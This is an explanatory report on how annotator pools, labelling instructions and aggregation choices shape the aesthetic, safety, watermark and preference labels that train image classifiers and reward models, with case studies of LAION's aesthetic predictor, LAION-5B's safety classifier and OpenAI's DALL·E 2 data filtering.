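# How annotators and labelling instructions shape the labels that train image classifiers

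## How a person's judgement of an image becomes a training label

An image classifier is a computer program that takes an image and returns a category, such as "dog", or a number, such as the probability that the image shows violence. Developers collect images that people have already judged and adjust the program until its output comes close to those judgements. A label is the single value that represents people's judgement of an image in this process. The people who judge the images are called annotators. Some are paid, some volunteer, and some do not know that anyone will use their votes as data.

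Classifiers like these sort much of the training data for image generators, which are programs that produce pictures from written descriptions. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes a typical case. Before training the generator, its developers filtered out images using a safety classifier (which estimates whether an image is sexual, violent or otherwise disallowed), an aesthetic predictor (which scores how much people are likely to enjoy an image) and a watermark classifier (which detects visible ownership marks).

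### From several answers to one label

A label starts with an annotator answering a question about an image. The labelling instructions are everything the annotator reads or sees before answering, including the scale, the rules and any examples. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) gives the question for the widely used LAION-Aesthetics Predictor as "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" For a safety label, the annotator might be asked whether the image breaks a written policy.

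Several annotators often judge the same image, and the developer has to reduce their answers to one value. Developers usually take the mean of numerical scores and the majority vote on categories, so an image that three of five people call violent gets the label "violent". Both methods discard the spread of opinion. Ten people who all give a picture 6 produce the same mean as five who give it 10 and five who give it 2. More is lost for pictures that divide opinion. On one photography competition site, these tended to be the unconventional ones, and Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that a predictor trained on average scores cannot take that into account.

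### From labels to a score

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) summarises the standard design of an image classifier, which has two parts. A feature extractor turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a simple final layer turns the embedding into a prediction.

Many scoring models take their embeddings from CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 images with their captions. One network converted each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another did the same for each caption. Training increased the similarity between the embeddings of each image and its own caption, and reduced it for the billion or so wrong pairings in the batch. As a result, images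 that people describe in similar words tend to have similar embeddings.

Nobody taught CLIP what is beautiful or safe. To make an aesthetic predictor, a developer computes the embedding of every labelled image and fits a small model on top, in the simplest case a weighted sum:

score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ + b

The e's are the numbers in the embedding, and the fitting procedure picks the weights w and the constant b that bring the scores closest to the labels. Schuhmann settled on a linear model of this kind. Once fitted, the model can score billions of images that no annotator ever saw. If the annotators were partial to sunsets, the weights will add to the score for whatever in the embedding goes with sunsets, and sunset images across the whole collection will score a little higher.

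Some newer pipelines use a general vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, instead of a purpose-built predictor. In *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), such a model places each image in one of four bands for aesthetics, from 0–25 to 76–100. The final score is the average over the bands, weighted by the probability the model gives each. No annotator rates these images, so people's tastes affect the score only through what the model learned in training, although someone still has to write the question and the scale.

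### From a score to a decision

Setting a threshold turns a scoring model into a yes-or-no classifier. In threshold filtering, developers use such a cut-off to decide which training images to keep. *Mage-Flow* (2026) admits an image to the first stage of training if its safety score is at most 0.1 (higher means less safe), its watermark score is below 0.5 and its aesthetic score is at least 4.5. For the final stage, the watermark limit drops to 0.05 and the aesthetic minimum rises to 6.5. Together with other filters, the removal of near-duplicates and the addition of some synthetic images, these thresholds reduced a raw collection of about 10 billion captioned images to about 1.3 billion.

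Images seldom have an obvious dividing line between one label and the next. *MONET* (2026) ordered images by the score from its own safety detector and found a gradual change from harmless to explicit. It also ran a detector that outputs only 0 or 1, based on a built-in threshold, and judged many of the rejected images to be only mildly unsafe or not clearly unsafe.

A small shift in scores can greatly change how many images pass a fixed cut-off. By Schuhmann's count, 3 million images in the LAION collection scored 6.25 or more, but only 625,000 scored 6.5 or more. If a question worded to draw higher scores had raised every score by a quarter of a point, a cut-off of 6.5 would have let through almost five times as many images. *Intern Lumina U2* instead keeps the top 70 per cent of images by aesthetic score, so raising every score equally would not change its selection. In *Decision System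 Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) models panels of judges mathematically and derives the same contrast between ranking candidates and holding them to a fixed cut-off.

Neither kind of cut-off corrects for a bias that raises the scores of only some images. In Arbuzov's model, if annotators' bias raises the scores of images with some trait by b and lowers the scores of the rest by b, the rest need an unbiased score 2b higher to pass the same cut-off. If annotators marked landscapes half a point up and abstract paintings half a point down, an abstract painting would have to be a full point better than a landscape to pass.

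### Where the scores go

Developers use these scores to filter training images, tune a generator, choose among its outputs and block outputs. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds reward models in all four roles. In the narrow sense, a reward model learns from people's choices between generated images and then scores new images for a given prompt, but Abdel Magid and colleagues also call aesthetic predictors reward models.

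*Mage-Flow* tunes its image generator in repeated rounds. For each prompt, the generator produces a group of candidate images, an automatic judge scores them, and a training step shifts the generator towards the high scorers and away from the low ones. For prompts about visual appeal, the judge uses a written rubric whose criteria include lighting, composition and colour harmony, so the generator comes to produce the qualities the rubric rewards more often.

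Best-of-N selection leaves the generator unchanged. The developer has it make N pictures and shows the user the one with the highest score, which is often the one the scorer overrates most. In an example from *Flash-BoN* (2026), the reward model ImageReward gave by far the highest score in the set to a picture containing a banana, which the prompt had ruled out. Selecting by an aesthetic score can also make pictures less faithful to their prompts. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025), searching for a high aesthetic score lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and searching for a high CLIP score lowered the aesthetic score. Either search could still improve the overall verdict of a separate automatic grader.

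OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a final blocking step, in which a safety model checks each finished image against the company's policies and withholds any it classifies as violations. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had written to provoke forbidden images. For one of the two new models, 1.09 per cent of the prompts produced an unsafe image that the system failed to block. That figure depends on automated policy labels, which OpenAI warns may contain errors.

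### One image, two pools

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of annotators can decide whether an image passes a cut-off. Suppose that group A gives a photograph an average score of 6.9, group B gives it 5.7, and the cut-off is 6.5. Suppose also that the aesthetic predictor exactly reproduces the mean score of its annotator pool (the people whose judgements make up the dataset).

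If 80 per cent of the annotators are from group A, the photograph scores 0.8 × 6.9 + 0.2 × 5.7 = 6.66 and goes into the training set. If the two groups are equal in size, the same ratings give a score of 0.5 × 6.9 + 0.5 × 5.7 = 6.30, and the photograph stays out. The score reaches the cutoff of 6.5 when two thirds of the annotators are from group A.

Changing the question can also change the label. Suppose the pool is still 80 per cent A, but the question is now how skilfully the photographer worked instead of how much the annotators like the result. If both groups score the photograph 0.3 lower on skill, its mean falls to 6.36 and it fails. With the evenly split pool, a wording that raised both groups' scores by 0.3 would bring the mean to 6.60, and the photograph would pass.

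Majority voting is also sensitive to the mix of annotators, but in a cruder way. Suppose the question is whether the photograph is beautiful, and 65 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B answer yes. In the pool that is 80 per cent A, 58 per cent say yes, so the label is "beautiful". In the evenly split pool, 47.5 per cent say yes, so the label is "not beautiful". In both pools, a large minority disagrees with the label.

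### Why more annotators do not always help

People misclick, get tired and rate the same picture 6 on Monday and 7 on Tuesday. These errors are random, so their effect on the mean rating shrinks as the number of annotators grows. If individual ratings in the example have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the typical error of the mean is about 0.67 with five ratings and about 0.11 with 200. But if 80 per cent of the annotators come from group A, the mean approaches 6.66 as the sample grows, which is the wrong estimate for a public divided evenly between the groups.

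Averaging annotators' labels does not remove a tendency they share. In Arbuzov's model, if the lasting biases of k judges have a correlation of ρ with one another, the panel removes bias only as well as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent judges would. Twelve judges with similar training, at an assumed correlation of 0.9, remove bias only as well as about 1.1 independent judges. Their random error still falls to 0.29 of one judge's, so the panel looks much more reliable than it is. The model concerns judges in general, such as grant panels and interviewers, and the figure of 0.9 was not measured on image annotators.

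Adding annotators can make majority-vote labels less accurate. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) explains that voting copes well with rare, independent mistakes and with biases that differ from person to person, as when a teenager and a protective parent rate the same film. But when annotators share a bias, voting can amplify it. If each annotator independently has a 60 per cent chance of mislabelling an image, the majority will be wrong about 65 per cent of the time with three annotators and about 98 per cent of the time with 101.

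Random slips and shared preferences also affect training differently. A classifier trained on many thousands of images can average out random slips, even with only one or two ratings per image, because the slips are unrelated to what the images show. If raters share a preference for a certain kind of picture, the classifier will learn that preference.

### Bias needs a reference

Calling a label biased means comparing it with something. *ECCV Caption* (2022) notes that "bias" has several senses, and defines the bias of an annotation process as the gap between the labels it produces and the true ones. This definition works where a true label exists, but for many questions about images it is less clear what the true label would be. The sensible comparison depends on whether the annotators are reporting a fact, applying a rule or expressing a taste.

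Instructions have to define what counts as a watermark, even though whether an image carries one is a question of fact and an annotator who overlooks one has made a mistake. For example, annotators may doubt whether a painter's signature counts. Pradhan and colleagues raise similar doubts about the question "Is there a dog in this image?", asking whether wolves, wax models and partly visible dogs count. A developer of self-driving cars and a shop that sells toys would want different answers.

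When annotators label whether an image breaks a safety policy, the correct answer is the one the policy gives, even if they disagree with it. Some companies therefore use policy-trained annotators, who learn to apply the written policy instead of their own views. Factual labels cannot simply replace labels about rules. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same objects differently when asked a factual question than when asked whether the object violates a rule, and that models trained on the factual answers make notable errors when used to identify violations.

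Taste has no such external check, so an annotator who gives a picture 4 cannot be wrong about how much they like it. A label can still misstate what a specified population thinks. The 6.66 in the example is 0.36 too high for a public split evenly between A and B, but correct for a public that is 80 per cent A. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that the labels developers collect are a poor proxy for the views of the people a system affects. It also argues that recruiting a more diverse pool is not enough to fix this, partly because the average of a handful of annotators can differ greatly from the average of everyone.

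Some tasks don't clearly have either one truth for everybody or a separate truth for each person. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as a noisy reading of an underlying true value and offers a method for judging which of the two applies to a given task. Label bias, then, is a systematic difference between the labels obtained and those that a stated population or a stated rule would give. For plain facts, the rule is to report what the image shows.

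### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers have studied several points on the path from judgement to generator, but no single method covers all of it. Records such as blog posts, code and dataset descriptions can show who the annotators were and what question they answered, but not how other people would have answered it. Researchers can use statistical theory to calculate how far a label will move for a given mix of annotators, and to define measures of agreement between them, but they still have to measure the inputs.

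Controlled experiments give the strongest evidence about the effect of an instruction's wording, because researchers can show the same images to comparable people under different instructions. Comparisons of annotator groups show how much the groups disagree, but not how much of the disagreement comes from the trait that defines the groups rather than from other differences between their members.

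Auditors examine a finished classifier's scores for patterns, sometimes using counterfactual images, which differ in one attribute, such as apparent race, and otherwise match as closely as possible. An audit can show a bias without showing where it came from. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this limit and try to get around it by tracing how the LAION predictor was developed. Tests on generators come closest to what users see, but annotators may not have caused a change in the pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues list the images and prompts in the training data and the design of the scoring model as other possible sources.

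## Records of how aesthetic and preference labels were collected

LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets and models, announced the second version of its aesthetic predictor in August 2022. According to Schuhmann, LAION's founder, the Stable Diffusion team trained the first version of its image generator on images that the predictor had scored 5 or higher. Taylor and colleagues had to work out from scattered documents whose taste the predictor reflected.

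Their method, trace ethnography, relies on the records people leave as they work, whereas ethnographers usually spend long periods watching and interviewing a group. The scholars who proposed the method used Wikipedia edit histories to reconstruct how a vandal was blocked. Taylor and colleagues read LAION's announcement, the predictor's code, the pages that host its three training datasets and the only academic paper about any of those datasets. Web searches for one dataset, LAION-Logos, found only texts that alluded to the announcement. The researchers then searched LAION's public server on Discord, a chat platform, and found a link to an unlisted ten-minute video from 2022 in which Schuhmann explains how he built the predictor and where he stored the logo ratings.

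Documents like these are better evidence of what someone decided than of why. Taylor and colleagues could establish which datasets Schuhmann used, but his reasons for choosing them remain unknown. They warn that trace ethnography is no substitute for interviews and long observation.

### Who rated the images

The predictor's training set contained 428,632 images, each rated from 1 to 10. The images came from AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), which contains competition photographs; Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, which contains AI-generated pictures; and LAION-Logos. The table gives the counts and descriptions that Taylor and colleagues compiled.

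| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2012 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Mean ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Median ratings per image | 201 | 1 | 1 |
| Annotators | Members of a photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Type of rating | Relative to a contest theme | Absolute | Absolute |
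| Did the image makers consent? | No | Yes | No |
| Did the annotators consent? | No | Yes | Yes |

Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) copied the photographs and votes in *AVA* from DPChallenge, an English-language website where members enter themed contests and score one another's work. One contest, "Skyscape", asked members to make the sky their subject. *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis* (Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin, 2014) reports that the contest drew 136 photographs and 16,009 votes in a week of July 2010, or about 118 votes per photograph. Members could not see each other's votes or comments until voting closed, which kept early voters from influencing later ones.

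These annotators cared about technique. Marchesotti and colleagues found that 77 per cent of the comments they searched, which members had left on the photographs, contained at least one technical word, such as "exposure" or "lighting". Members chose which contests to vote in, and Murray and colleagues found that four of the five contests with the most votes per photograph involved nudes or lingerie.

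The voters' locations are harder to establish. Taylor and colleagues infer that they were mostly Western, because the site is in English and less than a third of the world's population was online in the years AVA covers, 2002 to 2012. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp looked at the site's leaderboard of the 50 most active reviewers. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95 per cent were in the United States, Canada or Europe. Those 50 people had written more than 7.5 million reviews, but AVA contains about 54 million votes (255,530 images × an average of 210.1 votes each). Even if all those reviews were votes in AVA, they would make up only about 14 per cent of the total, so the leaderboard doesn't show where most of the votes came from.

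The ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions came from a much smaller group. John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, the company that released Stable Diffusion, collected them with a Discord bot. Volunteers typed a description, the bot generated pictures, and volunteers scored the results. In *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, Biderman describes the scores as ratings of "aesthetic value" and says every user agreed to put their prompts, pictures and ratings in the public domain.

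The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4 per cent of the roughly 176,000 ratings, or about 3,100 each, while the other 244 gave about 90 each. The dataset's documentation, as Taylor and colleagues quote it, describes the participants as mostly open-source AI developers and enthusiasts, and warns that their taste will "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". It assumes that most lived in the United States and Europe, but nobody surveyed them.

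*Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, the bot's code, which Pressman published under the account name JD-P, passed the generated pictures through an upscaler, a program that enlarges images. According to the accompanying notes, this upscaler "typically produces horribly artifacted upscales" and often ruins the picture. Some low scores may therefore reflect damage from the enlargement rather than dislike of the picture's subject or style.

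Schuhmann collected LAION-Logos to teach the predictor to distinguish attractive from unattractive lettering in images. The images came from LAION-5B, LAION's collection of 5.86 billion captioned images from the web, and 18 LAION volunteers rated them. Taylor and colleagues think the volunteers probably knew that their ratings would go into a dataset. The people who made the images gave no consent.

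### Where the counts differ

LAION's own figures do not all match the table. Schuhmann gives 176,000 "image - rating pairs" for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, while Taylor and colleagues count 146,372 images. The two figures are consistent, since 146,372 images with an average of 1.2 ratings each make about 176,000 ratings. Biderman puts the whole collection at more than 238,000 images, so about 90,000 apparently had no rating. Buschek and Thorp describe the 176,000 as the top-scoring images in the collection, but the figure appears to be the total number of ratings.

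The discrepancy for LAION-Logos has no such explanation. Schuhmann's announcement gives 15,000 images, but Schuhmann's dataset page, *aesthetic-logo-ratings*, has about 26,700 rows, which is consistent with the table. Counting ratings instead of images would not explain the difference, because 15,000 images at 1.48 ratings each would have about 22,200 ratings. The dataset may have grown after the announcement.

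Every photograph in AVA has at least 78 votes, and one has 549, so the labels are far more precise than the announcement suggests by saying that most photographs have "several" ratings. The announcement also rounds the number of photographs to 250,000.

### How Schuhmann built the predictor

The first version of the predictor learned from only 5,000 ratings, all from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. For the second version, Schuhmann added the other two datasets and tried several small neural networks. Some of the more complex ones predicted the annotators' scores slightly more accurately, by both mean squared error and mean absolute error, but he chose a linear model because he preferred the look of the images it ranked highly in LAION-5B.

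He chose the mix of data in the same way. In the video, he says that "from my subjective taste" it worked best to include every dataset once, so each dataset's influence was proportional to its number of images. He also says he can no longer find some of the code he used to prepare the data, and asks for volunteers to recreate it.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor was designed to the taste of one man. This fairly describes the final choices, because Schuhmann relied on his own eye and rejected models that fitted the ratings better. But by his account they fitted only slightly better, and all the candidates were trained on the same ratings, which came from other people.

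### Votes on a theme

DPChallenge told its voters to rate every photograph from 1 for a "bad" photo to 10 for a "good" one, and to keep "in highest consideration the topic of the challenge". Another undated version of the rules has the same instruction about the topic but reserves 10 for "a perfect photograph". Under either version, a beautiful picture of a beach could deserve a low score in a contest about skyscrapers. The predictor receives only the picture, so it would learn to associate the beach with a low score.

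The people who voted on 60 per cent of the predictor's training images were therefore not answering LAION's question about how much they liked the picture. Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, also objects that no literature supports using the liking question to measure aesthetics, although the alternatives Offerman tested did no better.

Some themes also drew lower scores than others. Murray and colleagues list "Despair" (an average of 4.79), "Fear" (4.80) and "Pain" (4.82) among the lowest-scoring contests, whereas "Skyscape" averaged 5.64. Suppose that one photograph scores half a point above the average for "Despair" and another scores 0.3 below the average for "Skyscape". Their labels are:

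"Despair" photograph: 4.79 + 0.50 = 5.29

"Skyscape" photograph: 5.64 − 0.30 = 5.34

The predictor learns to rank the sky photograph above the photograph of despair, although the sky photograph did worse than its rivals and the photograph of despair did better. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model trained on such scores may confuse a picture's mood with its quality.

Subtracting each contest's average from its photographs' scores would remove this difference, and AVA includes the contest for every image, which makes the correction possible. But it would also remove real differences in quality between contests. Two of the five highest-scoring contests were "masters' studies", open only to members who had already won awards, and their high averages probably reflected better photographs. Weaker entries might also explain part of the low average for "Despair". Separating the effect of the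 theme from the quality of the entries would require entering the same photographs in contests with different themes.

### One vote against two hundred

If individual ratings of a picture have a standard deviation of s and n people rate it, the standard error of the average is s/√n. Assuming a spread of 1.4 points, the typical errors are:

200 votes: 1.4/√200 ≈ 0.10

1 vote: 1.4/√1 = 1.4

A typical AVA label is thus 14 times as precise as a label from one volunteer. If a generated picture would average 5.5 across all raters, a single vote would fall below 4.1 or above 6.9 about a third of the time. Yet the predictor treats both kinds of label alike. A copy of its code in IQA-PyTorch, a public library of image-quality models (*Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*), trains by default on a column called "avg_rating", which holds one average per image however many people voted.

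Simulacra Aesthetic Captions and LAION-Logos together supply 40 per cent of the labels but only about 0.4 per cent of the votes. Weighting each image by its number of votes would go too far the other way, because AVA would then drown out the other two datasets and the predictor would learn almost nothing from generated pictures. A standard statistical compromise gives each image a weight of

1 / (τ² + s²/n)

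where τ is the typical error that the model would make even if every average were exact. With τ at 1 point and s at 1.4, a photograph with 200 votes counts about three times as much as a picture with one.

In Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, the same few people rated so many of the pictures that their personal dislikes could form consistent patterns, which would do more damage than random errors. Assuming that the 50 most active volunteers spread their ratings over the images much as the others did, roughly 30 per cent of the predictor's training labels are based on their judgements.

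### What the averages discard

Murray and colleagues published the full distribution of votes for every photograph so that others could study disagreement among voters. They show why the distribution is useful with an entry to a contest called "Faceless", which averaged 5.46, close to the middle of the scale. Its votes had a variance of 5.27, or a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The comments suggest that many voters found the picture funny and others may have found it rude. The average makes the photograph look mediocre, though very few voters may have thought it was.

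Murray and colleagues looked through examples and concluded that unconventional photographs divide voters, but they did not measure the effect. Of the 20 contests with the least disagreement, 11 were "free studies", which let members photograph anything they liked. Murray and colleagues suggest that voters in the other contests disagreed partly about whether a picture fitted the theme, not only about taste.

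The AVA paper also criticised earlier research for using scores without examining how people gave them. Without that context, it argued, "it is difficult to understand what the aesthetic classifiers really model". The AVA dataset includes the distribution of votes for each photograph and the contest it was entered in. Ten years later, LAION trained its aesthetic predictor only on the average scores.

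### From a plausible origin to a cause

The predictor gives high scores to realistic pictures, and Taylor and colleagues suggest this may be because most of its training images were photographs. The records are consistent with this explanation, but also with others. CLIP, the model that converts the images into numbers, may represent realistic scenes in a way that makes it easy for a linear model to score them highly. Schuhmann's preference when he chose between models may also have contributed. The records can't settle the question, but retraining the predictor without AVA, or with each contest's average removed, would help to separate these explanations.

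To collect more ratings, LAION arranged for users of the Stable Horde, a network of volunteers who lend computing power for generating images, to rate the resulting images. LAION expected this to yield millions of rated images. *The image ratings are flooding in!* reports about 192,000 ratings after roughly two weeks, more than Simulacra Aesthetic Captions contains. About 91 per cent came through a single app, ArtBot, and the totals do not show how many people were rating. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a new aesthetic predictor.

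### The choices behind reward models

The usual formula for training a reward model on people's choices estimates the probability that they prefer image A to image B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the model's scores for the two images. Only the difference between the scores matters. If a gloomy prompt lowers both scores by a point, the probability stays the same. Comparing pictures made from the same prompt therefore avoids the main problem with AVA's themes. It does not settle what "prefer" should mean, and the best-known datasets gave their annotators different answers.

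For Pick-a-Pic, anonymous users of a web app typed their own prompts and chose between the resulting pictures. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes the instruction as "Click the image you personally prefer." Because the users had written the prompts, they knew better than any hired annotator whether the pictures matched the request. But the users' interests also determined the subjects of the pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier study that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. And because the users were anonymous, we cannot tell from their choices which population's taste a model trained on them has learned.

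The annotators for ImageRewardDB did not write its prompts, which came from DiffusionDB, a collection of real requests by anonymous Stable Diffusion users. Mannering and colleagues report that annotators ranked four images by "image-text alignment, high fidelity, and harmlessness". Abdel Magid and colleagues add that the annotators first scored each image on these three qualities and then gave a ranking consistent with their scores. This procedure can reveal when an annotator's ranking contradicts their own scores, but not whether two annotators agree or whether a whole pool of annotators shares a preference.

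The Human Preference Dataset (HPD) series mixed personal taste with qualities that are easier to check. Mannering and colleagues give a single description of the data collection behind HPSv2 and the newer HPSv3, two reward models trained on the series. By their account, annotators ranked four images while considering "personal aesthetic appeal", "text-image alignment" and "image quality". Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the second version, HPDv2, somewhat differently. They say annotators judged how well an image matched its prompt and how good the image was, with quality taking precedence. HPDv2's makers also used ten image generators and had a language model rewrite prompts from DiffusionDB to improve them and remove bias.

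The wording matters most when an image is good in one respect and poor in another. Suppose a prompt asks for a woman with a dog. One picture is a flawless portrait with no dog, and the other shows both but looks slightly blurred. Under the order of priority that Abdel Magid and colleagues describe for HPDv2, annotators should choose the portrait. A Pick-a-Pic user can choose either. An ImageRewardDB annotator has to weigh the missing dog against the blur before ranking the pictures. In each case the dataset records a winner, but a reward model given only the winner has no record of whether beauty, sharpness or the dog decided the choice.

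One annotator's ranking of four images produces six pairwise comparisons (4 × 3 / 2), but these are not six independent opinions. An annotator who strongly likes a certain kind of face can influence several comparisons at once.

Mannering and colleagues found that the reward model trained on ImageRewardDB favoured attractive faces less than models trained on the other preference datasets. They suggest this may be because ImageRewardDB's instructions put the least emphasis on personal preference. The datasets also differ in their prompts, annotators and image generators, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the wording. To test that effect, they ran a separate experiment in which only the instruction changed.

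Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an analysis that found gender and racial preferences in the datasets used to train two reward models, PickScore (trained on Pick-a-Pic) and HPS. These datasets record annotators' choices, so the preferences were present before any reward model learned from them. They may arise because annotators favour some groups of people, because image generators draw some groups better than others, or both.

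## Records of how safety and watermark labels were collected

When LAION released LAION-5B in March 2022, it published the probability that each image is unsafe and the probability that it carries a watermark. Many of the labels behind these probabilities came from a search tool, whereas the aesthetic predictor had learned from scores that people gave to individual pictures.

### LAION's safety classifier

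Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022, *LAION-5B*) gathered the training images by first choosing five categories and some keywords for each. They then searched LAION-400M, their earlier and smaller collection, for images whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of the keywords, and put every image the search returned in the matching category. They also added pictures from WikiArt, a website of paintings, and Danbooru, an archive of anime-style art.

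The paper names the categories without defining them. *NSFW Detection Machine Learning Model*, by a developer with the account name gantman, uses almost the same five categories for another open-source classifier and describes each in a few words. LAION does not say whether it took its categories from there. "NSFW" stands for "not safe for work", and "hentai" is pornographic anime.

| Category | LAION's training images | LAION's label | gantman's description |
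|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | 369,507 | Safe | Safe-for-work neutral images |
| drawing | 39,026 | Safe | Safe-for-work drawings, including anime |
| porn | 207,969 | Unsafe | Pornographic images, sexual acts |
| sexy | 37,914 | Unsafe | Sexually explicit images, not pornography |
| hentai | 28,134 | Unsafe | Hentai and pornographic drawings |

An annotator who went by the name "sexy" would probably put a photograph from a lingerie catalogue in that category, and it would count as unsafe. An annotator who went by gantman's description might decide that the same photograph is not sexually explicit and choose "neutral", so it would count as safe.

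All the unsafe categories concern sex. A painting of a massacre would belong under "drawing" and count as safe, so a developer who filters only on LAION's "unsafe" score will leave most violent images in the data. LAION used a separate tool, Q16, to tag violence, weapons, racism and other disturbing subjects. Q16 can also tag Halloween costumes and scenes from films or games, and Schuhmann and colleagues let users decide what to remove.

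The search that helped pick labels for the safety classifier relied on CLIP embeddings, and the final classifier learned from CLIP embeddings too. If CLIP placed photographs of breastfeeding close to a keyword for pornography, the search would label them as pornography and the classifier would easily learn the mistake. Only a person looking at the pictures could catch it. *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the training data as "not fully manually annotated", so people checked some of the labels, but it does not give the share.

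LAION hired no crowdworkers. Schuhmann and colleagues credit the whole dataset to unpaid open-source researchers and developers. The contributor list at the end of *LAION-5B*, Beaumont's (2022) announcement of the dataset, names one person for annotation, Robert Kaczmarczyk, who labelled samples for safety, watermarks and caption quality. Others may have helped, since Beaumont also mentions that several people disagreed about watermarks.

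People did label the test images by hand. The final classifier correctly classified 96.1 per cent of 3,000 of them, half safe and half unsafe. In another hand-checked test, an earlier version based on a different network caught 96.45 per cent of the sexual images but also rejected 7.96 per cent of the harmless ones.

These figures do not carry over directly to the web. Beaumont reports that the final classifier gave about 3 per cent of LAION-5B a probability above 0.5 of being unsafe. If it had wrongly flagged 3.9 per cent of the safe images there, those errors alone would have come to nearly 4 per cent of the collection, more than it flagged in total. Either its mistakes in the test were mostly unsafe images it missed, or the safe images in the test were harder to classify than ordinary web pictures. A developer can't work out from the accuracy figure alone how much sexual material is left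 after filtering.

LAION had also used CLIP embeddings to screen out illegal images, but some got through. After links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found, LAION worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford Internet Observatory on a cleaned version. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that 2,236 links were removed. LAION found them by comparing its data with more than 16 million hashes, short codes computed from known illegal images and web addresses, so nobody at LAION had to look at the pictures. The method relies on specialists' earlier judgements and can't find an illegal image that is missing from their lists.

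### The labelling loop for DALL·E 2

OpenAI relied more directly on annotators when it filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* sets out the procedure:

1. OpenAI wrote a specification of the categories it wanted to remove.
2. It gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category and trained a first classifier on them.
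3. To find false alarms, it set the classifier's threshold so that it caught nearly every violation along with many harmless images. Annotators labelled the images it flagged.
4. To find missed cases, it trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which known violations they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled images for pictures that looked similar, and annotators labelled those too.
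5. It ran the improved classifier on the whole dataset, with a threshold that favoured removing too much over removing too little.

The third and fourth steps are forms of active learning, in which annotators next label the images a model has probably misclassified. This saves a great deal of work, because DALL·E 2 trained on hundreds of millions of images and a random sample would contain few violations. The search for false alarms also exposed annotators to fewer unpleasant images, since most of those it sent them were harmless.

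Active learning makes labels less consistent because it concentrates annotators' time on images that are difficult for the classifier, many of which are probably close to the edge of the written definition. Two annotators who would agree on 99 out of 100 ordinary images may disagree on many of these. Their interpretation of the definition therefore affects the final classifier more than it would if they labelled randomly chosen images.

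Neither search is likely to reveal a type of violation that was absent from the first few hundred examples. In the search for false alarms, annotators see only what the classifier already flags, and the search for missed cases starts from violations that annotators have already labelled. If the first examples of violence were all photographs, both searches might miss violent engravings. OpenAI acknowledges the limit of the search for false alarms and added the search for missed cases to address it.

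OpenAI chose its final threshold on the grounds that a model can learn more later but has difficulty forgetting what it has learned. The filters removed about 5 per cent of DALL·E 2's training dataset, or at least ten million images. OpenAI acknowledges that most of these images did not break its content policy; many only resembled images that did. It lists its category definitions among the possible reasons the filters removed more images of women than of men.

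According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, DALL·E 3's data filters extended those for DALL·E 2 and also covered images of some hate symbols.

LAION and OpenAI would have given some pictures opposite labels. Suppose an oil painting shows a battlefield with severed limbs in the foreground. Under LAION's five categories, it is a drawing without sexual content, which counts as safe. An annotator for OpenAI's graphic violence filter would have good reason to mark it for removal, unless the specification made an exception for art. OpenAI's post does not include the specification, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made one.

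### Contracted workers in Kenya

OpenAI's post refers to "labelers" without identifying them. Most of what journalists have established about OpenAI's contracted labellers in that period comes from a *TIME* investigation and concerns text. The investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four employees of Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya.

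From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled them in three teams, one for each subject. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said wages were higher, from $1.46 to $3.74, and that the $12.50 also covered its other costs.

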